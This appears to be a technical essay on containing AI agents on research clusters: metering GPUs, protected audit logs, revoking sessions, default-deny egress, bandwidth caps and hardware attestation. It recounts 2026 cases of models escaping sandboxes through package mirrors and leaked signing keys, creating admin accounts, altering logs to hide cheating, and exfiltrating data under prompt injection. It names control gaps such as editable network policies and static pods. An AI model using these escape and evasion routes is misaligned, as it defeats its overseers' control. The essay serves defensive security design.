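Suppose a cluster has 4,096 GPUs, which can supply 98,304 GPU-hours a day. On one day the meters record 91,400 GPU-hours, and approved jobs account for 90,100 of them. The remaining 1,300 GPU-hours equal about 54 GPUs running all day, or nearly seven eight-GPU machines.

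The metered total is too imprecise for this gap to be a clear warning. An error of 1% in that total is 914 GPU-hours, or about 38 GPUs running all day, so the true gap could be anywhere from 386 to 2,214 GPU-hours. Even on a day when the two totals agreed exactly, an error of this size could hide two unapproved copies of the 384-GPU-hour evaluation, or 91 of the 10-GPU-hour deployments that worry Redwood Research. To detect one such deployment from the total, the company would need a meter accurate to about 0.01%.

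Errors of around 1% arise easily. If approved jobs run for an average of 6 hours, and each holds its GPUs for 3 minutes after the scheduler records its end, the meters will show about 750 GPU-hours that no approval covers.

Adding up the time people approved, instead of the time their jobs used, causes a worse error. If jobs use 90% of their approved time on average, approvals for the same day would total about 100,100 GPU-hours. That is 8,700 more than the meters recorded, so the report would show a surplus and nobody would notice the 1,300 GPU-hours.

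The company therefore has to match each device and process separately. A program on each machine can record once a minute which processes are using each GPU, and a central service can then apply this rule:

```text
for each process on each GPU, each minute:
    find the pod or Slurm job that contains the process
    find the approval for that job
    require the approval existed before the job started
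    require the approval covers this minute
    require the scheduler gave this GPU to this job
    require the running image's hash == the approved hash
    otherwise report the machine, GPU, process and minute
```

The name of the process doesn't appear in the rule because whoever starts a program can choose its name.

For 4,096 GPUs with one process each, this produces about 5.9 million records a day. At 200 bytes each, they take up 1.2 gigabytes, which is very little for a cluster of this size. Monitoring what agents think and do takes far more resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers.

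In the invented case, matching might divide the 1,300 GPU-hours like this:

| Finding | GPU-hours | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs still shutting down after their recorded end | 750 | Corrects the recorded end times |
| Hardware tests by the operations team | 320 | Gives the tests their own identity and a standing approval |
| A notebook with a known owner but no approved request | 150 | Asks the owner to get approval or close it |
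| Processes on one machine with no job | 80 | Investigates at once |

The last row shows one eight-GPU machine running for 10 hours. It makes up less than 0.1% of the day's total, but it leaves 4,800 records that match no job. A deployment on 10 GPUs for 1 hour would leave 600 such records.

Matching works less well when the unapproved activity is inside an approved job, as the table of launch paths shows for sessions, pools and inference servers. The agents in OpenAI's July incident started in evaluations that the company was running deliberately, so most of their GPU time would probably have matched a request. Unusual calls to OpenAI's identity services triggered the alert that led the company to the agents on 19 July. Responders then found six pods that the models had created. Matching could have reported those pods earlier, but only if it also covered machines without GPUs, since a pod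 doesn't need a GPU to control other systems.

### Who controls the meter and the log

Reconciliation is only as reliable as the two records it compares. The program that reports GPU use runs on the machine it measures, so anyone with administrative rights on that machine could make it underreport. The rack's power supply and the network switch have their own counters, which provide a second measurement from outside the machine and can be run by a different team. These counters can't show which job is running, but if a machine reports idle GPUs while drawing full power, someone should inspect it.

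If a machine with eight GPUs stops reporting for an hour, the company should count eight unexplained GPU-hours, not zero. Numbering the records in sequence lets the company notice when some are missing.

The main record for the control plane is the Kubernetes audit log, which Kubernetes' *Auditing* says can show what happened, when, who initiated it and from where. The API server can write the log to a file on its own machine, but then whoever administers the control plane also controls the evidence of how they used it. The server can instead send records to another service over the network as they are created, so a separate team can hold them. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* describes how the API server in Google's managed version of Kubernetes sends its entries to a system that Google runs. Google then writes them to the customer's logs.

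An audit policy sets which events the API server records, so someone who can change it can stop the server from creating new records, even if stored ones are protected. Changes to the policy therefore deserve the same review as changes to the admission check. Whatever the policy, direct requests to a kubelet or to the cluster's database produce no entries in the audit log, according to the Kubernetes project, so an empty log doesn't prove that nothing ran.

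The records should go to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't let job submitters change or delete old ones. The list of approvals needs this protection as much as the meter readings do. Otherwise, someone could start a job and add an approval for it later. The store's administrators should not run research jobs, and research agents should only be able to add records about their own work.

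There is some evidence that this separation matters with current models. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors used. This was a fairly mild test because the models rarely tried to deceive human reviewers, but the outcome would have been worse if the graders had relied on logs that the models could edit.

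### Revoking a principal and ending its jobs

Once an investigator finds a suspicious job, someone has to stop it, along with anything else the same principal started. Suppose the problem is `agent/coder/session-9034`, which submitted the example evaluation. Responders would:

1. Revoke the session at the issuer, so it can't submit jobs or obtain new tokens. If they searched first, the agent could launch more jobs in the meantime.
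2. Find everything that descends from the session. This includes the sub-agent `session-9035`, the job `eval/run-4821` and its eight pods, any tasks the agents sent to worker pools, and any machines they created.
3. End those jobs and sessions, and revoke their credentials.
4. Check the meters to confirm that the GPUs have gone idle.

The evaluation runs under the service account `eval-runner`, so revoking the agent's session doesn't stop it. Disabling that account would interrupt every other evaluation that uses it. To stop only the right job, responders need a record linking each job to the session that submitted it. The admission check should write this record itself, using the token it has verified. Any job that launches other jobs should pass the session link on to them.

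How to end a job depends on how it started. On Kubernetes, responders have to delete the job and not just its pods, or the job controller will create replacements. If a kubelet started a pod from a file on its own machine, it will keep the program running and recreate the pod's entry on the API server if someone deletes it, according to the Kubernetes documentation. An administrator has to remove the file or disconnect the machine from the network. On Slurm, ending a job also ends any login sessions that the optional module has attached to it.

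If an intruder has had administrative rights on a machine, ending the processes isn't enough, because the intruder's other changes may remain. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and rebuilt the affected cluster. Responders should copy the disks before reinstalling, or they will destroy the evidence of what ran.

Revocation also fails if someone can issue new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache and used it to regain administrator access, so they didn't need any particular token to stay valid or any program to keep running. In such cases, revoking individual sessions won't help until responders replace the signing key.

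### How OpenAI halted its models, and what it plans

OpenAI's response in July shows how hard it is to stop every job that uses a particular model. On 20 July, responders ended the six pods, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and blocked the cybersecurity evaluation from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July, teams had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down. A complete record of which jobs had loaded which weights would have let responders find it on the first day.

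Deciding to stop a job can take longer than stopping it. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to halt it. The agents continued until the package service they were misusing failed on 4 July.

OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. In the most serious cases, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. The company says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though this is its own judgement in hindsight.

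Under this rule, a job could run for an hour after the system first finds a problem. The 64-GPU evaluation would use 64 GPU-hours in that time, over six times as much as Redwood Research's small deployment. There is less to deliberate about when a job matches no approved request, so a company could reasonably stop the job first and ask its owner afterwards.

The incident report, published in August, also says that OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. Responders could then stop every run of an evaluation without knowing who launched each run or where. OpenAI has not said how the tools will determine a job's type. If they rely on a label written by the submitter, they will miss any job whose label is wrong or missing. The type should come from the approved request, and the halt command should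 also be able to select jobs that have no request.

Without such tools, an operator can pause jobs broadly and let them resume one at a time. OpenAI did this straight after the incident. It paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. This method stops even jobs that nobody has identified, provided the pause reaches every machine, and they stay stopped because no one requests their return. It can also delay work for weeks. On 18 August, four weeks later, a significant number of workloads involving OpenAI's upcoming Astra model were still paused.

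## Network egress limits attached to a job's identity

OpenAI's pause in July blocked workloads until someone had reviewed them. A network can permanently apply the same approach to egress, which is traffic that leaves a workload, a cluster or the company. Under default-deny egress, the network refuses every outbound connection that no rule permits, so a new job can't reach anything until somebody gives it a list of allowed destinations.

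A list of forbidden destinations works only if its author thinks of every harmful one. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper recommends listing what is permitted instead, because mistakes are easier to notice. If a permitted list omits a destination that a job needs, the job fails and its owner complains, whereas nothing fails when a forbidden list omits a harmful destination, so nobody finds out.

Egress limits apply regardless of what the program or agent intends. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, its coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the agent's user, a monitor checking for departures from the user's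 wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file access and outbound connections would have stopped this.

### One connection from the example job

The approved specification for the 64-GPU evaluation lists one destination, `storage.lab.example`. Suppose that an hour into the run, a library in the program tries to download a word list from `files.example.org`, a public website. The colleague who approved the job knew nothing about this download. Six points on the way out can refuse the connection:

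| Point | What it can check | Authority needed to change its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The process that opened the connection | Control of the sandbox's configuration |
| Machine | The pod and the destination's address | Administrative rights on the machine |
| Cluster policy | The pod's namespace and labels, and the destination's address | Permission to edit network policies |
| Name lookup | The website's name | Control of the lookup service |
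| Gateway | The job's identity, the destination and sometimes the request | Control of the gateway or the approvals it reads |
| Company firewall | The addresses at both ends | Control of the company's network |

A sandbox may have no network connection, or only one to a proxy, a service that makes connections for other programs. A download then fails immediately. If the sandbox lets the download through, a packet filter in the machine's kernel can still drop its packets.

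The cluster policy is a set of rules that administrators write once for many machines. Kubernetes lets every pod connect to anything until a network policy applies to it. After that, the pod can reach only what a policy lists. This policy covers all pods in the `evals` namespace and lets them reach the storage service's address:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
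  name: evals-egress
  namespace: evals
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - ipBlock:
            cidr: 10.20.0.15/32
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 443
```

The policy also needs an entry for the name-lookup service, and another if the eight pods exchange data. If the cluster has no network plugin that enforces policies, Kubernetes accepts the file but doesn't restrict traffic.

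Ordinary network policies can only add permissions. If any policy that applies to a pod allows a destination, the pod can reach it, so anyone who can create policies in `evals` can widen the access of every evaluation there. Agents that edit infrastructure configuration may have this permission. The network team should therefore approve policy changes, whoever proposes them.

The plugin enforces the cluster policy on each machine, usually through the machine's kernel. Someone with administrative rights on the machine could disable both the packet filter and the policy, so the two don't give independent protection. A job that asks to use the machine's own network connection may also escape the policy, so the admission check should refuse such jobs.

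Before connecting, the program has to use a lookup service to turn the name `files.example.org` into a numerical address. For an evaluation like this one, the service should resolve only approved names. This is a weak barrier by itself, because a program that already has the address can skip the lookup. A program may also be able to reach the internet through the lookup service if the service forwards queries to outside servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that in September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly internet-free sandbox reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* says it did so through a misconfigured lookup service.

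Traffic leaving the cluster is supposed to go through the gateway, which looks up which job sent each request and whether that job's approval includes the destination. The company firewall drops any traffic to the internet that doesn't come from the gateway. The firewall's rules are crude, but it runs on separate equipment, so taking over an evaluation machine gives no control over the firewall.

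### Addresses and identities

The policy above filters by address and applies equally to every evaluation in the namespace. An administrator could write a separate rule for the addresses of the example's eight pods, but Kubernetes assigns these when the pods start and reuses them afterwards. If the evaluation ends at 16:00, another job could receive one of its addresses a few minutes later, and a firewall with the old rule would let that job through. Destination addresses are also imprecise, because a hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated websites from one address.

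An identity rule names the job instead. The job connects to the gateway over mutual TLS with its SPIRE certificate, and the gateway applies a rule like this:

```text
allow(connection):
    job = name in the certificate, once the certificate passes its checks
    approval = the approved request recorded for job
    require approval has not been withdrawn
    require job is still within its approved time
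    require connection.destination is in approval.network
    record job, destination, time and bytes sent
    repeat these checks every minute while the connection is open
```

Unlike the admission check, this rule is enforced at every connection. If the colleague withdraws the approval, the job loses external network access within a minute, even if it keeps its GPUs.

| | Address rule | Identity rule |
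|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Whatever has the address now | One job, on any machine |
| When the job ends | The rule stays until someone deletes it | The gateway refuses further connections |
| What the log shows | Two addresses and a port | The job, and through it the approval and the engineer |
| What it relies on | An accurate record of addresses | The issuer, the registry and the job's private key |
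| Changes to programs | None | The program must connect through the gateway |

Some network plugins, such as the open-source Cilium, can match rules on a pod's service account without requiring changes to programs. But all evaluations that run as `eval-runner` then get the same network access, including any that need less. Rules that match ordinary labels are worse because they let the submitter choose the job's network access.

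An identity rule also can't detect a borrowed identity. It is best to combine the two types of rule, so that the gateway filters traffic by identity and the firewall uses an address rule that lets only the gateway out. A forged certificate might still pass the gateway's check, but the forger's traffic would have to go through the gateway and would be logged there.

### Seeing the request as well as the destination

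Almost all websites use TLS, so a filter between the job and `files.example.org` can't read their traffic. It can see the destination's address, the amount of data and usually the site's name, which most programs send unencrypted when they connect. A proxy that inspects requests acts as the endpoint of the job's encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a second connection to the site. It could allow the download of one named file and refuse an upload to the same site.

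A proxy that inspects traffic can read every password and file that jobs send through it, so an intruder who takes over the proxy can read them too. Inspection also requires programs to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's, and some do not. A company may reasonably inspect requests to outside sites and use simpler filters for internal services that already authenticate each job.

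Anthropic learned from an outside report that the network filter in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, could let an outsider obtain a user's files. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and its filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an outsider's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

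Anthropic now thinks of each entry on an egress allowlist as a "capability grant". Allowing a destination allows every function there, including ones the list's author never considered. The company added a proxy that lets requests through only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an outsider's key no longer works. It put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. A cluster gateway can tell jobs apart by their certificates, so it can run outside the sandbox, where code in the job can't alter it.

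In the example, permission to reach `storage.lab.example` may allow the job to do much more than read a checkpoint, because a storage service typically also lists files, accepts uploads, and creates links that let other people download a file. If people outside the company can use those links, the job can send data out through an internal service. The storage service should let `eval/run-4821` read one checkpoint and one set of test questions and write to one results folder, and refuse everything else.

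The fault in Cowork was in a proxy that Anthropic wrote, while the widely used isolation software around it had been dependable. The design above carries a similar risk, because a gateway that reads a company's own approval records will contain custom code. The company can keep that code small by using an established proxy to handle the traffic and writing only the approval lookup.

### Ways out through shared services

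A job with no direct internet access may still be able to use a service that has it. Before July, OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software packages from an internal mirror, a local copy of public package sites, instead of contacting those sites directly. Some also used a web cache that retrieved pages for them. OpenAI says it intended this design to reduce outside access while keeping the environments usable. In the July incident, the network controls blocked a direct connection to the internet, but the models reached it through the package mirror.

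To find such paths, a company has to list the services each job can reach and then everything those services can reach. For the example job, the list might look like this:

| Service | What the service can reach | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A second data centre, for backups | Let only a separate backup account start transfers |
| Package mirror | Public package sites | Have another machine download and check packages, and give the mirror no outbound access |
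| Web cache | Live websites | Serve saved pages only |
| Metrics and logs | An outside monitoring company | Collect the data internally, and have another service forward it |
| Login service | An outside sign-on provider | Have the job use certificates from an internal issuer |
| Name lookup | Name servers on the internet | Answer from a fixed list |

In each case, the service the job connects to no longer has outside access, which is left to a separate service that takes no instructions from jobs.

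This problem is common and extends beyond one package mirror. After July, OpenAI cut many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents attack its training environments. In almost every remaining service, the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software and tightened the restrictions further.

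The number of services matters even when each is fairly safe. If each service has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service has a flaw is 19% with two services and 41% with five. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it is too low when capable models search for flaws.

### What the companies changed in 2026

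By the end of August, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. It said most of this security work came before the incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Those evaluations ran in another organisation's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the rules on Anthropic's clusters had no effect. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

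Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators who test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to run those tests without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the evaluator keeps the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic has also deployed a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect when a model in its own evaluations unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

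OpenAI's plan, published the same month, addresses indirect paths more explicitly. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even through another service, apart from a cache for workflows that need one. Two separate layers enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. Technical controls also stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new routes out. OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising one workload or one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

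A second layer of egress limits helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If each layer has a gap 5% of the time, both have gaps at once only 0.25% of the time. But if the same configuration file controls both layers, one bad edit opens both, and the second adds almost nothing. Different teams should therefore approve changes to each layer. It is just as important to keep jobs from changing their own limits, because a job that can edit firewall rules can let itself out no matter how many layers there are.

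In October, OpenAI went further and stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* introduced an "offline world" for them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes this as a large store of indexed web pages that agents can browse without accessing live sites. Training had resumed on 1 October. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, again presents sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research.

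The evidence for all these changes comes mainly from the companies themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The strongest reason to believe the network limits improved is that OpenAI published unflattering results from its own tests of them.

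### Bandwidth caps

A company can also limit how fast data leaves. A bandwidth cap is useful for protecting model weights because they are so large. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending a one-terabyte checkpoint over a link of 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Slower links take proportionally longer:

| Cap on outbound traffic | Time to send 1 TB | Most that can leave in 2 hours | Most that can leave in 6 hours |
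|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 900 GB | 2,700 GB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 90 GB | 270 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.9 GB | 2.7 GB |

The third column is relevant because responders need time. After the September incident, a reviewer at OpenAI acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. In two hours, a job could send out 90% of a one-terabyte checkpoint at 1 Gbit/s, but less than 0.1% of it at 1 Mbit/s.

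The cap has to apply to the combined traffic leaving through the exit. If each of the example's eight pods had its own 1 Mbit/s allowance, the job could send a terabyte in under 12 days. If 50 such evaluations ran at once, they could together send 400 Mbit/s, or a terabyte in 5.6 hours. Even at 1 Mbit/s, a smaller model of 100 gigabytes would take a little over 9 days to send.

Large legitimate transfers need their own route. Copying a one-terabyte checkpoint to another data centre every day takes an average of 93 Mbit/s, and raising the general cap to allow this would remove most of the cap's value. The company can instead let one service copy checkpoints to fixed destinations after a person has approved each checkpoint.

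Anthropic announced caps of this kind in May 2025, as part of the stricter security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It called the caps preliminary and expected to lower them until an intruder would have great difficulty removing a model before someone noticed. Anthropic's August 2026 post lists the default block on outbound traffic but gives no rate for the caps. OpenAI's August plan includes a related measure, volumetric detection, which raises an alert when an approved connection carries an unusual amount of data. Unlike detection alone, a cap slows a leak even if nobody is watching.

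Egress caps do little to stop small transfers. A 2,000-byte credential takes 0.016 seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s. A model writing 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, produces 3,200 bits a second, so the same link could carry the output of about 300 copies of the model. A cap low enough to make stealing a model's weights impractical would still let an unauthorised agent send messages, give instructions or attack other companies' systems, so the list of allowed destinations has to prevent those.

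### What research loses

These rules barely affect the example evaluation, because everything it needs is in storage. Other work depends on outside resources. Engineers install new packages, some datasets change daily, and developers who train agents to use websites want them to practise on real ones. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. OpenAI said in August that its security changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research.

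Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has questioned whether a full air gap, meaning physical separation from the internet, would be worth the expense. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he told Fortune that research teams would have to work at the data centres. Default-deny egress is much cheaper because people can still connect to the cluster from elsewhere, but it is weaker because any remaining connection could have a flaw.

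Packages are easier to handle, because an internal mirror can hold everything that teams commonly use and someone can review requests for the rest. If 5% of 1,000 daily jobs need a new package or destination, and each request takes 10 minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 8.3 hours a day on requests. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that waiting for an answer would hurt research more than the expense of paying reviewers.

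A job with internet access but no model weights can save live data to storage, where a second job with the weights but no internet access can read it. This works for a daily set of news articles, but not for an agent that has to fill in a form on a real website and respond to what happens. OpenAI has given up that kind of live practice in its most advanced training for now. According to Engadget, the company considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation, and will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It hasn't said what improvements would be enough. If training on offline pages produces worse agents, the pressure to restore live access will grow.

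Blocking the internet can also make agents more likely to look for ways around the block. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for another way to get them and tried to compromise the package mirror. Anthropic now tells evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. Before a company blocks a destination, it should check which tasks depend on it. When the gateway refuses a connection, it should return a clear refusal that names the team that can grant an exception, so the agent has an acceptable alternative to trying again.

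A firm network boundary can reduce the need for other supervision. Users of Claude Code had been approving about 93% of its permission requests, a sign that many had stopped reading them. After Anthropic introduced a sandbox that denies network access by default, those requests fell by 84%. Those users were working on their own computers, so the reduction on a research cluster could be different.

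### Jobs that never leave the cluster

Egress rules restrict a job that has to communicate with the outside, but an unauthorised job may not need to. For instance, an agent could use the example evaluation's identity to run its own copy of the model. The checkpoint comes from an approved destination, and the copy could work on the company's own code or training data. The gateway and the firewall would not block the job, because it would never request `files.example.org`.

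Default-deny rules between workloads inside the cluster reduce what such a copy can do. If the evaluation can reach only storage, it can't contact the code repository or another team's jobs. OpenAI's two layers restrict both internal and external destinations for this reason. But restrictions between jobs are harder to maintain than those at the edge, because research jobs legitimately exchange a lot of data.

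Network rules also cover only network traffic. According to Engadget, OpenAI's red-teaming agents found a way to pass information between isolated tasks through a processor that the tasks shared. OpenAI responded by adding checks for collaboration to its monitoring. Another remedy is to give a high-risk job whole machines. This would add little expense for the example job, which already uses all the GPUs on its eight machines, but much more for small jobs that normally share a machine.

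## Hardware attestation of the machines a job runs on

The packet filter, the GPU meter and the SPIRE agent run on the same machine as the job, where someone with administrative rights could falsify what they report. *RFC 9683*, an IETF guide to checking network equipment, calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Hardware attestation addresses it by having a chip record what the machine loads and sign the record with a key that the machine's software can't read.

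### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

The IETF's architecture for Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out in *RFC 9334*, gives names to the parties involved. For one of the eight machines in the example evaluation, they could be:

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The machine, with its eight GPUs |
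| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The makers of the processor and the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The team that publishes machine images, and NVIDIA for its GPUs |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | A service that the security team runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The service that holds the key to the checkpoint |

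RATS uses "verifier" more narrowly than most identity systems, in which the service that checks a credential also acts on it. The verifier role in RATS covers only the checking, although one service can have both roles.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and presents that result to each service it needs. In the background-check model, the machine sends the evidence to each service, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model requires fewer checks by the verifier. For example, eight machines that each use four services need 8 checks instead of 32. However, a machine may change after the verifier checks it, so the signed result should expire quickly.

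### Measured boot

Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip that SPIRE can use to identify a machine. It has between 8 and 24 registers, each large enough to hold one hash. Software can't write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with a new measurement and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

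During start-up, each component hashes the next one before running it and extends a register with the result. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new result joined end to end. A small piece of code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the first piece of code, so every later measurement depends on that code being sound.

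In this example, a toy function replaces the real hash. It multiplies the register's old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0.

| Component | Measurement | Register | Measurement with another boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 85 | 329 | 519 | 763 |
| Kernel | 630 | 803 | 630 | 861 |

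The firmware and kernel are the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 803 to 861. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the boot loader came before the firmware, the original three measurements would give 239.

A malicious boot loader could record a false measurement of the kernel. In the toy version, recording 572 instead of 630 would return the register to 803. With a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a measurement that leads to a chosen value. The firmware also records the boot loader before it runs. Software can't remove that record because the hash works in only one direction, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

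To check the machine, the verifier sends it a random nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called a quote. The nonce stops the machine from reusing a quote from when it was healthy. The machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log, confirms that they match the signed ones, and then compares each log entry with its expected value. The log doesn't need separate protection against tampering, because any change to it would produce different register values.

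A compromised machine could still pass the request to a healthy machine and return that machine's quote. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this with two certificates that contain the same serial number, one for the key that signs quotes and one for the key that authenticates the connection.

### Confidential virtual machines

Measured boot shows which kernel a machine started, but its administrator can still read a job's memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this because the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both work this way and produce a signed report on the virtual machine. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also produce their own signed reports.

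| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The virtual machine's initial contents | The same, plus later boot stages in registers that work like a TPM's | The GPU's firmware and configuration |
| Versions and settings | Processor firmware, and whether debugging is allowed | The same | Driver and firmware versions, and whether confidential mode is on |
| Space for the requester's data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A nonce |
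| What signs it | A key specific to the processor | A key held by an Intel program on the host, which a key specific to the processor certifies | A key that the GPU creates at start-up, which a key built into the GPU certifies |

Software inside the virtual machine can use the 64 bytes to add its own data to the report, such as the hash of a public key. A company can later use that data to connect the report to a particular job.

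### Checking the processor and its GPUs together

A confidential virtual machine is of little use to an AI company unless its protection also covers the GPUs. In confidential mode, a GPU and the virtual machine agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send each other.

Before this, a verifier has to confirm what the GPU is. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's list of expected measurements for those versions, and compares them one by one with the measurements in the report.

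RATS calls a machine like this a composite device. One part, here the virtual machine, collects evidence from the others and sends all of it to the verifier. The verifier must first accept the evidence about the virtual machine, because the GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. The virtual machine's software links that GPU to this machine, because it opened the encrypted connection to the GPU. If the evidence about the virtual machine is false, the verifier can't rely on that link. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by passing NVIDIA's check with a report from a GPU in a different computer.

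Several GPUs in one machine now work together in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of models running on eight B200 GPUs inside one TDX virtual machine, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs.

Jobs that span machines are worse off because confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with the network card. The data must instead pass through the processors at both ends and over the encrypted link to each GPU, which carries about 10 gigabytes a second. Training clusters often give each GPU a network connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so most of that capacity could go unused. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. A newer standard called TDISP would let a confidential virtual machine take secure control of the GPU and the network card,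 but the system they tested did not yet have the hardware and driver support. For now, a company should assume that confidential mode would considerably slow a large training run across many machines.

The example evaluation can avoid the problem by loading a separate copy of the model on each machine. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the eight in each machine have 1,464 gigabytes, enough for a one-terabyte checkpoint and some working space. Each machine can run an eighth of the questions, so GPUs on different machines never have to communicate. The verifier would check 72 reports, 8 from processors and 64 from GPUs.

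### What confidential mode costs

In measurements from 2026, the slowdown from protection ranged from almost nothing to large. Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 machine with and without protection, and Schambach and colleagues did the same with an H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers the earlier H100. All three studies used TDX.

| GPUs | Work | Cost of protection |
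|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 answering 32 requests at once, with 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% less output |
| 8 B200s | The same | About 3% less output |
| 8 B200s | The same, with 256 tokens out | 14.4% less output |
| 1 B200 | A small model on standard serving software | 35% to 39% |
| 8 B200s | Training a dense 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13% longer per step |
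| 8 B200s | The same training with 8-bit numbers | 24% longer per step |
| 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, with 128 tokens in and out | 35% to 74% longer between tokens |
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 30% more delay |

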